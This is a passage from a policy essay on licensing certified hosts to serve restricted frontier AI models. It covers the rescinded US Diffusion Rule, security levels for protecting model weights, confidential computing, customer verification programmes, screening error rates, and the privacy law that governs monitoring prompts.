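| Reports to BIS | Chip inventories twice a year | The same, plus a list of current customers |

Universal users had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and could place no more than 7 percent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have put up to 500,000 abroad, with no more than 250,000 outside the partner countries and no more than 70,000 in any single non-partner country, such as Brazil.

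These limits controlled where the computers were located but had little effect on who used them. The rule expressly allowed validated users to sell API access to models and to rent out chips for inference, unless the United States placed equivalent limits on domestic computers. The rule certified the places that held the weights, so a law on certified access would have to add most of the duties towards customers.

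Most of the duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025 and the rest on 15 January 2026, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The main reasons given in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) were that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

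A year after the announcement, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. BIS did not formally remove most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

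For 18 months, the regulations contained duties that the agency had told its staff to ignore. A host that had spent money on compliance in early 2025 would have gained little from it. Because the main deadlines never arrived, nobody learned how many hosts could have met the conditions.

### The certification file

A certification file for a hosted model could take most of its parts from the Diffusion Rule and add the duties towards customers that the rule left out.

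| Part of the file | Evidence from the host | What the regulator could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership and jurisdiction | Owners, lenders and managers, with their foreign ties | Private pressure on an owner or employee |
| Buildings and networks | A yearly report from an outside assessor | Changes after the assessor leaves |
| Protection of weights | A list of every copy and everyone who can reach it | Copies that nobody recorded |
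| Separation of customers | Tests in which one account tries to reach another's data | Flaws the testers didn't try |
| Logging | Sample requests traced back to an account | The person behind a shared login |
| Cutting off a customer | A timed drill | The same customer returning under another name |
| Incident reporting | Past reports and a contact on duty at all hours | Thefts the host never noticed |
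| Audit | Access for inspectors and five years of records | Records the host falsified |

**Ownership** comes first because guarding the building does little good if the owner wants to give the weights away. The Diffusion Rule borrowed its test from the rules for American defence contractors that handle secrets. BIS would have looked at a company's finances, its leaders' links to China and other embargoed countries, and any record of unauthorised technology transfers. The company also had to report shares or debts held by organisations from those countries. A company listed on a stock exchange in the United States or a partner country could leave out investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, but private companies had no such allowance. The dollar limit would nearly always have been the lower one, since $1 million is only 0.01 percent of a company worth $10 billion.

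The location of a data centre also affects how well a provider can protect model weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) warns that protecting them will be much harder in countries whose intelligence services operate against businesses on their own soil. A host there could pass every technical test and still have to let officials in. The Diffusion Rule required procedures to prevent the seizure of chips, but a company can do little against its own government.

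**Buildings and networks** are easier to inspect. The rule banned windows in the core server areas and required either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Hosts had to vet anyone who could enter unescorted. For network security, they had to meet the strictest level of FedRAMP, the American programme that checks cloud services before federal agencies use them. That level, FedRAMP High, has about 400 security controls, and the rule added nine more from the government catalogue that FedRAMP uses. One of the nine requires testers to try to get past the building's physical barriers.

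The large American cloud providers already sell services that meet FedRAMP High, so the requirement would have cost them little. That standard was a reasonable starting point, but it is designed to protect sensitive government data. Certification would need to require more to protect a file that a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to copy.

### Five levels of protection for weights

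The most widely used scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It estimated how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker, and defined a security level (SL) for stopping each class. The levels are cumulative, so a provider at SL3 should also stop attackers in the two lower classes.

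| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
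| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably feasible for states but not for the first three classes of attacker. A host certified at SL3 might therefore have no defence against them. States can also reuse their tools, which makes each attack cheaper. RAND gives the example of a flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or discover. An agency that can already exploit such a flaw can use it on another target for very little.

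The experts agreed that employees are a serious risk, though they disagreed most about what states can do. The Diffusion Rule required a programme for detecting insider threats and barred people who had worked for the military or intelligence services of an embargoed country. Background checks would not catch someone who takes a bribe after joining, so a host also needs to limit what any one employee can do. It could require two people to approve each new copy of the weights and keep the number of copies small. These limits matter because some developers still keep weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

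Model weights are large, which makes their theft easier to detect. RAND put the leading models of 2024 in the terabytes and expected them to grow, so a host can watch for unusual amounts of data leaving the building. The Diffusion Rule required the host to work out how fast each connection to the weights needed to send data, and then cap it at that rate. If the weights could leak through the connection within six months at the permitted rate, the host could offer access only through a narrow, thoroughly reviewed API.

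For a model of 2 terabytes, the arithmetic is:

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds in six months ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

A chatbot that writes 100 tokens (word fragments) per second sends each user perhaps 400 bytes per second, so about 320 simultaneous users would reach the limit. Almost any commercial service would therefore have needed the reviewed API, which the rule allowed for inference. The cap would have been more useful on the connections that engineers use, where a few terabytes leaving overnight should set off an alarm.

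Developers have said a little about how their security compares with RAND's security levels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported having more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and approval by two people for sensitive access. It designed them mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and excluded state operations aimed specifically at the company. That level of protection is close to SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities. Neither statement would be enough for a certificate, because a regulator would need an outsider to check the controls.

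Published safety frameworks provide even less to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may guard its weights better than it promises in its framework. But many commitments used phrases such as "as appropriate", which an auditor could not test.

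SL5 is a poor condition for a certificate today because hosts could not meet it, though it is the obvious goal for a model that a hostile state would badly want. The necessary buildings and hardware take years to plan. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, calls for a national effort to make SL5 possible. Under the plan, the White House would coordinate two to three years of work on hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations. A regulator could reasonably start at SL3 and announce a date for SL4, reserving SL5 for models that should stay with a very few hosts. It would have to accept that a determined state might steal a model from an SL3 host.

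Research methods can leak too, because an employee can pass them on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to cover them. A host that only runs finished models has fewer of these secrets than a developer.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Hosts commonly encrypt weights on disk and in transit, but a processor normally needs them unencrypted in its memory to run the model. An administrator with enough control over the machine could copy them from there. Confidential computing removes much of this risk by encrypting the memory too. The processor holds the key and decrypts data only inside a protected area, so an administrator who reads the memory gets encrypted data.

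The developer still needs to check that the remote machine really works this way, and can do so through remote attestation. When the machine starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer installed. After checking that the signature is valid and that the fingerprint matches that of the approved software, the developer sends the key that unlocks the weights. If someone has altered the software, the fingerprint won't match and the weights stay locked.

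This would let Anthropic give a certified host an encrypted copy of a model that the host's staff could not read. Anthropic could also withdraw the model by refusing to send the decryption key the next time a machine started, without relying on the host to delete anything.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws, so an approved program with a serious bug would still get the key. Customers also still receive the model's answers, so the method does not prevent distillation.

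Physical access is harder to defend against. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix, uses equipment costing less than $1,000. The researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, watched the encrypted traffic, and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. An attacker could use those keys to forge an attestation, and the researchers showed that this also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A remote hacker could not do this, but a dishonest host could, because it has physical access to its own servers.

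Ansari reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing 20 controls on running models in general. Fifteen already had commercial versions of the underlying technology, but none of the 20 was adequate against a host with the resources of a state. The regulator could therefore accept confidential computing as good protection against hackers and most employees, but it would still have to send inspectors to check who can open the server cabinets.

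### Controls on individual customers

Cloud platforms already have many of the controls needed to separate customers and cut them off. Each customer has an account, and the customer's administrators decide which employees and programs can use which models. The platform can block an account, or offer a model only to accounts on a list, as AWS did with Claude Mythos Preview. These controls work on accounts and on keys, the long passwords that programs use to identify themselves.

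The file should include the results of a drill in which the inspector picks a live test account, asks the host to cut it off, and times how long every key and open session takes to stop working. Other customers should notice nothing. A harder version would pick a customer of a reseller, whom the host normally can't distinguish from the reseller's other customers. The reseller could solve this by attaching a stable code to each customer's requests, so that the host could block one code and leave the reseller's account open. OpenAI's API already has a field for such a code. The drill should also test cutting off groups, such as the foreign users whom the government wanted to exclude in June 2026.

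The Diffusion Rule required hosts to log use of the models, including use through APIs and further training, and to keep compliance records for five years. That period suits records of who used a model, when and how much. Providers should not keep prompts that long, because a store of customers' confidential questions would be another target for thieves. AWS's 30-day retention period for prompts and outputs seems better, with longer storage only for accounts under investigation. Separate checks cover who the customers are and what they ask for.

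The rule was weakest on incident reporting. Hosts had to tell BIS if they stopped meeting a condition, but the only fixed deadline for reporting a theft was 30 days, and it covered only chips lost in transit. By then a thief with a copy of the weights could have passed it to anyone. The one-day limit for drug distributors would suit weights better, with the host providing details after it has investigated.

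### Who should issue the certificate

The regulator could examine each provider itself, license private bodies to do so, or have accredited assessors do the testing while the regulator makes the final decision.

A government agency has the clearest authority and can see classified intelligence about owners and attackers. It can also promise quick decisions. BIS said it would decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days and add no conditions beyond those in the rule, but it never had to do this on a large scale. An agency with few specialists would be tempted to trust what the largest hosts told it, or to approve renewals automatically, as the DEA did with doctors. Agencies are also subject to political pressure. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months before a new administration abandoned it. BIS issued the November 2026 rule on rented chips, but the Treasury and the National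 Security Council developed it.

Private bodies might find specialists more easily than a government agency would. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to set standards and certify AI developers. Developers would choose whether to join, and those that did would be audited every year. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model could not sue its developer for damages, unless the developer had been reckless or deceitful. Ball wants several certifiers so that they compete on cost and try different methods, including monitoring with AI.

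Competition also gives developers a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. To counter this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke the licence of a certifier that neglects its work, which would end legal protection for all its clients at once. A careful developer would then avoid a certifier known for careless clients.

This threat would be much less credible under certified access. Under Ball's proposal, developers would lose a legal shield but could stay in business. Hosts that lost a compulsory certificate would have to stop serving the model, and hospitals and banks that had done nothing wrong would lose access to it. A commission would therefore hesitate to carry out the threat against a certifier with several large clients, and the certifier would know it. The law would need a transition period in which another body could take over the certifier's clients. That would reduce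 the disruption for customers but also weaken hosts' incentive to choose a strict certifier.

Certifiers may also lack independence, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a frontier developer, and some will own its shares. Ball suggests making them sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off certifiers' boards, and capping the proportion of staff from the industry. Strict limits might leave a new certifier short of competent people.

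FedRAMP splits the work of approving a cloud service among several parties. In its traditional route, a cloud company first finds a federal agency that wants its service, then hires an accredited assessor to test its security. The agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the FedRAMP office reviews the file so that other agencies can reuse it. Because the company pays the assessor, the assessor has a reason to be lenient, as private certifiers do. The problem is milder here because the assessor can't issue the approval and can lose its accreditation for being lenient.

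FedRAMP's record on speed and cost is mixed. GAO reported in January 2024 that agencies and cloud companies put the cost of an authorisation at between tens of thousands and millions of dollars, partly because they had no guidance on which costs to count. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, said in the summer of 2025 that its final reviews had once taken more than a year and now took about five weeks. Those five weeks don't include the months a company spends preparing and being tested. The programme also began trying a faster route that needs no sponsoring agency, starting with its less strict levels.

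| Certifier | How hosts could capture it | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | It depends on the largest hosts for expertise | Too few specialists, or a change of government |
| Licensed private bodies | Hosts choose the most lenient | Few people are both expert and independent |
| Accredited assessors, with a government decision | Hosts pay and choose the assessor | Two queues, one for testing and one for the decision |

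The divided approach looks best for restricted models, with two changes. The regulator should assign the assessor and collect the fee, so that a host can't shop around. The regulator should also have a deadline for each decision and publish how often it misses them. Even then, assessors could be scarce. The Diffusion Rule accepted only those that had already completed a FedRAMP High certification, and a law that required every host to use this small group in the same year would create a long queue.

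### A mid-sized host applies

An imaginary company in Ohio owns 4,000 H100s and rents space for them in a data centre it shares with other businesses. It has 150 employees and mostly runs open-weight models for software companies. It now wants to offer a restricted closed model under a hypothetical domestic law that copies the Diffusion Rule's conditions.

A Singapore fund with a Chinese parent company owns 3 percent of the company's shares. Because the company is private, it must report the stake, and its other investors agree to buy the fund out. The building is a bigger problem because the landlord employs the guards and controls the doors. The landlord must sign its own certification, and other tenants' staff must stay away from the company's servers, so the company pays for a separate locked room. It already limits outgoing data and can cut off an account in ten minutes, and it buys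 dedicated storage for the model weights.

FedRAMP High is the condition that excludes the company. It wouldn't need a sponsoring agency, since the Diffusion Rule required only a yearly report from an assessor that the host met the standard. But it has never sold to the government and would have to build most of the 400 controls from scratch. Suppose the controls cost $3 million to build and $1 million a year to maintain, and the restricted model would bring in $10 million a year at a 15 percent profit margin before those costs. The company would earn $1.5 million a year, have $500,000 left after maintenance, and need six years to recover the $3 million. The model would probably be out of date within two years. A cloud company that sold $1 billion of access a year at the same margin could recover $3 million in about a week.

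The condition would exclude the company because of its size, even though it might be able to guard the weights. The regulator could reduce the cost by accepting a shorter list of controls against weight theft, especially for models in a less dangerous tier. The company could also rent certified machines from a large cloud provider, which would already have paid for most of the controls, but it would then depend on a competitor. Or the developer could keep the weights and run the model itself, while the company sells access as a registered reseller.

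## Checking customers and detecting misuse

A certified host has to decide which customers may use a restricted model and detect when they misuse it. American law doesn't yet specify how. The closest working examples are two company programmes for computer security specialists, whose legitimate work often triggers models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules for customers who want fewer of their requests blocked. OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, began in May 2026 and added two levels of access, Blue and Red, on 10 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

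Suppose a twelve-person firm in Denver wants to apply for access to a model that will write working attack code. Hospitals hire the firm for penetration testing, which means breaking into their networks and reporting the weaknesses.

### From application to refusal

The host first establishes who is applying. Anthropic asks an organisation for its legal name, address and registration number, and asks the person applying for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. A specialist company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them when needed, for example during an appeal (Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*). OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025 and at first allowed each ID to be used for only one organisation every 90 days (Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*, 2025). Now a person can verify only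 one account or organisation, and OpenAI may compare the company's details with business registers and tax records (OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*). These checks can show that the Denver firm exists and that a real person applied for it, but they can't show that the firm is honest.

A registration number doesn't show who owns a company either. Since September 2025 Anthropic has barred organisations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, such as China, from using Claude, wherever those organisations operate (Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025)). The ban includes any organisation in which such companies directly or indirectly own more than 50 percent. If a Chinese company owned 60 percent of a Cayman Islands holding company that owned all of the Denver firm, the firm could not use Claude.

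Anthropic did not explain how it finds such owners, and the details it asks organisations for would not reveal them. Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* suggests a longer list of details, adapted from banking. The customer would name its directors and board members, and give the nationality, date of birth and home address of every beneficial owner. American bank rules define a beneficial owner as anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company or has substantial control over it. This is a lot to ask of a small firm, but an ownership rule has little effect unless the host asks who the owners are.

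Next, the host needs evidence of what the customer will do with the model. For offensive work, Anthropic accepts a recognised testing accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a software flaw. A smaller testing firm with neither must have been in business for at least a year and employ two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also publish information about its services and supply a recent client reference, contract or test report. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn page usually isn't enough. Such evidence is harder for a criminal to fake than a description of planned work, but an honest new firm without an accreditation or public credit has to wait a year.

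The evidence determines the customer's risk tier. Anthropic has three:

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Penetration testing, writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays |
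| Specialized | Testing power grids, flight systems or transfers between banks | Organisations | 25 | None; the US government takes part in the review |

An applicant that qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while Anthropic considers the rest. OpenAI's tiers work similarly. Individuals can apply for Blue, which is meant for defensive work, while Red is for organisations. GPT-6 Cyber, one of OpenAI's specialised hacking models, requires separate approval even for organisations with Red access (OpenAI).

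The contract then makes the applicant's answers binding. Under OpenAI's terms for trusted cyber access, the customer guarantees that its answers are true and must report any important change. It may give access only to its own staff who need it, and must tell OpenAI at once if it suspects misuse. OpenAI can suspend the customer without a refund. If someone uses the customer's login in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages from OpenAI, the customer has to pay. These terms give an honest company a financial reason to supervise its employees and let the host cut off a customer without first proving a crime, though they would not deter a committed criminal.

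Monitoring starts once the customer has access. Anthropic requires most members of its programme to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for automated checks. Its staff can't read these conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, the automated system has flagged it. A tamper-proof log records each time they do (Anthropic).

Human review is slow, so the false alarm rate matters a lot. If a host handles 100 million requests a day and its system wrongly flags one in 10,000, it will get 10,000 false alarms a day, enough to occupy 100 reviewers who can each check 100 a day. The host would have to group the alarms by account and start with the accounts that had the most serious ones.

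If a reviewer confirms serious misuse, the host should report it to someone who can act on it. Banks report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A certified-access law would need to name a similar office, and could also let that office warn other hosts about the customer.

In October, Anthropic listed its reasons for refusing applicants. It may be unable to confirm who an organisation is, or it may fear that someone will divert the capability or that a government will force the customer to hand it over. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A refused applicant can still use the generally available models and can reapply after seven days. OpenAI's identity checks offer less recourse, because its staff can't override a result or explain it in detail.

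OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its own verification process, apologised, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of success (OpenAI). In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a forum post from August 2025, a customer complained of passing the identity check and still being refused, with no meaningful way to appeal. We can't tell from one complaint how common this is. But a customer who is wrongly refused can now go to a competitor, whereas under certified access they might have no other legal supplier. The law should therefore guarantee refused customers a reason and an appeal to a person, even if the host has to leave out details that would help an attacker.

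### What each company can see

The companies along the chain see different things, so the law can't give them all the same duties.

| Company | Records it has without reading content | Prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud that only rents out chips | Account, payment, internet addresses, hours of chip use, amount of data moved | Normally none, and encryption can make reading them impossible |
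| Cloud that bills for a model another company runs | Account, payment, amount bought | None needed for billing |
| Operator of the model | Account or key, volume and timing of requests | Both, unless the system is built to hide them from staff |
| Reseller | Its own customers' accounts and payments | Usually both, if requests pass through its servers |

A billing record could show that the Denver firm's spending tripled in March, but not whether the firm had won a large contract or begun attacking hospitals that had never hired it. The operator can read the attack code the firm requested but may still be unable to tell whether the hospital authorized the attack, because the hospital's permission is in a contract that the model never processes. For in-house testing teams, Anthropic therefore asks for confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.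 A host that suspected the Denver firm could similarly ask to see the hospital's written permission.

The operator also needs a working review process. AWS runs Claude on Bedrock, and its terms provide for human review by its own staff, but Anthropic says Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of safety flags that Anthropic's programme normally requires. For now, Bedrock customers can join the programme only if they already have an exemption from data retention. A regulator should check both that an operator has the data and that it can investigate a safety flag.

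### Ten attackers among 100,000 applicants

Even an accurate check will reject many more honest customers than malicious ones if malicious customers are rare. Suppose 100,000 customers apply to use a restricted model and 10 of them intend serious harm. If the host's check catches 95 percent of the malicious customers and wrongly rejects 1 percent of the honest ones, it will reject about 1,000 honest customers and 9 or 10 malicious ones.

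Malicious applicants refused: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

Honest applicants refused: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The host refuses about 1,000 honest applicants to stop 9 or 10 malicious ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it refuses are malicious. A refusal is therefore very weak evidence against anyone, and police who treated refused applicants as suspects would be wrong about nearly all of them.

A second review of the refusals greatly reduces the number of honest applicants turned away. Suppose experienced staff look at all 1,009 or so files, correctly clear 90 percent of the honest applicants, and mistakenly clear 10 percent of the malicious ones. About 100 honest applicants remain refused, and the host stops 8.55 malicious applicants on average. Compared with having no second review, the host admits roughly 900 more honest customers and one more attacker. At two hours a file, the work would take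 one person about a year.

Narrower tiers help even more if the host can separate the dangerous capability from the rest of the model. Perhaps only 5,000 of the applicants need attack code, and the other 95,000 would accept a protected version that requires no check. If all 10 attackers apply for the dangerous tier, the same check would refuse about 50 honest applicants instead of 1,000.

| Design | Honest applicants refused | Malicious applicants refused | Malicious applicants admitted |
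|---|---|---|---|
| One check for all 100,000 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, with a second review | 100 | 8.55 | 1.45 |
| One check for the 5,000 in the dangerous tier | 50 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, with a second review | 5 | 8.55 | 1.45 |

The calculation for tiers assumes that the protected version gives an attacker no useful help. If someone finds a way around its safeguards, 95,000 unchecked customers can use the same method. The error rates might also be higher in the dangerous tier, where honest and malicious applicants have similar skills and ask for similar things.

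Catching 95 percent is probably optimistic. A criminal who works for a real security firm could pass every check described above, and OpenAI tells applicants in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect its measures to stop all misuse. If a malicious applicant had an independent 5 percent chance of approval each time, ten attempts would give about a 40 percent chance of getting in (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Attempts at one host are not really independent, because the host can remember earlier refusals. Attempts at ten different hosts might be closer to independent, unless the hosts share information about applicants.

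### What banks pay for their checks

Banks have checked customers on a much larger scale. They must verify who their customers are, investigate the riskier ones more closely, and watch for unusual transactions. By Egan and Heim's figures, American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, nearly 180 times the $229 million that the 2024 federal budget allocated to FinCEN. A system like this costs the government little, since companies pay most of the cost and can pass it on to customers.

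Egan and Heim don't estimate how much crime the checks prevent. Banks filed more reports after the Bank of Boston penalty, but that doesn't necessarily mean more criminals were caught. A bank that fears a penalty has a reason to report any doubtful customer, which gives investigators more to read. The banking record is therefore good evidence that checks are expensive and that companies neglect them without enforcement, but much weaker evidence that the checks work.

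An AI regulator could avoid some of this uncertainty by measuring errors from the start. It could send hosts test applications with known faults, such as a hidden owner, and count how many they approve. It could also have independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of refusals. These tests would give rough estimates of the two error rates in the example above. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives such figures in its guidance to applicants.

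The cost depends mostly on how many applicants are checked. If each check cost $50, checking 100,000 applicants would cost $5 million, or about $526,000 for each malicious applicant stopped. Checking only the 5,000 in the dangerous tier would cost $250,000, or about $26,000 for each malicious applicant stopped. Either could be worthwhile if one attack might shut down a hospital network, but checking only the dangerous tier is clearly better value.

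### Customers of customers

These checks apply only to the company that opens the account. The Denver firm might pass them and then let a hospital use the model directly, or sell access to a stranger. The certified seller knows only the first buyer, just as AWS knew the reseller in the insurance example but not the insurer.

OpenAI bans Daybreak customers from reselling access, passing on other people's requests or building the model's reduced safeguards into a product. Companies that want to serve outside customers have to apply to a separate partner programme.

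Anthropic allows some outside use, and its rules depend on how much control the final customer has over the model. The Denver firm would need a second approval for a "managed service", in which its own staff operate the model and the hospital receives only a finished report. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw answers. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, because at that point the customer is effectively using the model. (Anthropic doesn't give this reason, but it is the obvious one.)

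| Remedy | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to pass on the checks | Each reseller must check its customers and require the same of any reseller below it | The least careful reseller decides who gets in |
| Registration of resellers | A regulator or host lists every reseller and can inspect it | Many small software companies would have to register |
| Ban on resale | Only the certified host may serve customers | Useful products disappear, and unofficial resellers ignore the ban |
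| Direct enrolment | The final customer proves its identity to the developer or host, even if it pays a reseller | The reseller has to reveal its customers to a possible competitor |

Anthropic already uses direct enrolment for coding tools and other outside platforms that run on Claude. A user of a participating tool follows a link to Anthropic's verification site and applies there, so Anthropic learns who the user is and the platform still keeps the customer. This works better than passing duties on to the platforms, because one organisation applies one standard to everyone. Applying is a reasonable step for someone who wants attack code, but it would be too much trouble for a claims clerk who wants a summary.

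Depending on the danger, a law could require direct enrolment for the most dangerous tier and registration for companies whose customers can prompt any other restricted model. A firm that delivers only finished work could be required only to know its clients and keep records. A complete ban would also shut out the specialists whom small hospitals hire because they lack security staff, so it makes sense only while hosts are still building these systems.

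### Getting around the checks

Applicants can lie about their plans, use false or borrowed documents, or hide behind a shell company. FinCEN has had trouble with shell companies for years. Customers can also split their work across several accounts or hosts, as money launderers do with deposits, so that none of it looks unusual. A host can look for accounts that share payment details or behave alike, but it needs help from other hosts to recognise the same customer elsewhere.

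Even a perfect identity check would not stop misuse through stolen logins, because the customer being checked is honest. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials taken from its business customers. Companies have responded with stricter sign-in rules. Individuals in Daybreak had to register a physical security key by 1 October 2026, on top of the government ID and customer checks described in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses. Anthropic makes members of its Defense tier replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting API keys from these members.

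Limiting the number of users also helps. If an organisation in Anthropic's Red Team tier exceeds its limit of 75 users on the developer platform, all of its workspaces lose their special access until it removes someone. That gives the administrator a strong reason to keep the list short, which makes a stranger easier to spot. The limit doesn't stop an approved employee from committing a crime, so hosts still need to monitor what users do.

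### Privacy and free speech

A host that looks for misuse in prompts may read trade secrets, medical details or a lawyer's advice to a client. Monitoring required by the government may also raise constitutional problems in the United States.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines these problems for laws that would make cloud companies watch customers who train large models. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so it normally doesn't cover a company that reads prompts under its own policy. But a company can become an agent of the government if it searches mainly on the government's behalf. American courts use several tests for this, including whether the government compelled the search and whether the company had its own reasons for it.

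Laws on images of child sexual abuse are the closest precedent. Online companies must report such images when they find them, but federal law doesn't require them to look. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned customers' files, partly because no law compelled the scan. Lu concludes that a duty to report known misuse is fairly safe, while a duty to search for it is much riskier. This is a problem for certified access, because a host that has to report only the misuse it notices has a reason not to look. Hosts could argue that they already monitor prompts to protect their own businesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI would have good evidence for this. A host that began monitoring only to get a certificate would have a weaker case.

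If the Fourth Amendment does apply, protection depends on the type of record. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose protection for information that they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this to the telephone numbers a person dials, but not to the conversation. Lu expects courts to treat records of accounts and computing use like the dialled numbers, but to protect encrypted content because encryption, like a lock, shows that the customer expected privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued against this view in 2001, comparing encrypted text to a message in a foreign language, which the police may translate if they can. Courts have not settled the question for cloud data, though more recent Supreme Court decisions on mobile phones favour Lu's view.

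The encryption argument is stronger for rented chips than for hosted models. A customer who rents chips can keep the encryption keys and prevent the cloud company from reading their data. A hosted model has to process the prompt in readable form to answer it, so the customer usually relies on the operator's promises. The operator can build a system that hides prompts from its own staff, and Lu's argument would apply again if a law made the operator undo this.

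Some courts have held that customers consent to a search by accepting terms of service that allow one, but others, including the appeals court in *United States v. Warshak*, have found that people can still expect privacy in their email when the provider reserves a right to look at it. Specific terms are safer than vague ones, so a certified host should tell customers plainly what it monitors and when it will contact the authorities.

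If software flags a conversation and the host forwards it unread, an official who opens it may see more than anyone at the company did. Two federal appeals courts have held that this goes beyond the company's own search, but two others have allowed it in similar cases. It is safer for a host's employee to confirm the misuse before reporting it, or for the government to get a warrant.

Lu's other objection rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually accept rules that make companies disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. A requirement to report names, payments and hours of computing should pass this test, but a requirement to judge whether a customer's model could serve malicious purposes might not, because that judgment is partly an opinion. A certified host's reports should therefore describe what the customer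 did and leave that judgment to investigators.

Lu also argues that the government can't force a company to write software that breaks its own encryption, because code can be a form of speech and writing it would contradict the company's public promises about privacy. Apple raised this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking an attacker's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in and the court never ruled on it. The argument is less certain than the one about searches, because courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a judge might put a decryption tool in the second group. Lu's objection that such access is too broad is more convincing, since it's hard to justify opening every customer's data when very few customers are suspects.

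Supporters of customer checks reply that hosts can keep useful records without reading any content. Egan and Heim would rely on chip hours, the type of computing cluster and how its chips are connected, which the host already knows from the customer's order. Lu agrees that such records raise few constitutional problems but warns that regulators also learn less from them. The records may be enough to reveal a very large training job. When a customer uses a finished model, they mainly help investigators trace an attack to an account after it has happened. They would rarely show that the Denver firm had begun attacking hospitals without permission.

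Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are an attempt at a compromise. The logs can stay in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's automated systems send alerts to the customer's security staff, and nobody at Anthropic needs to read the conversation. Anthropic designed the safeguards with more than 100 customers, including large banks whose rules restrict who may see certain information. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

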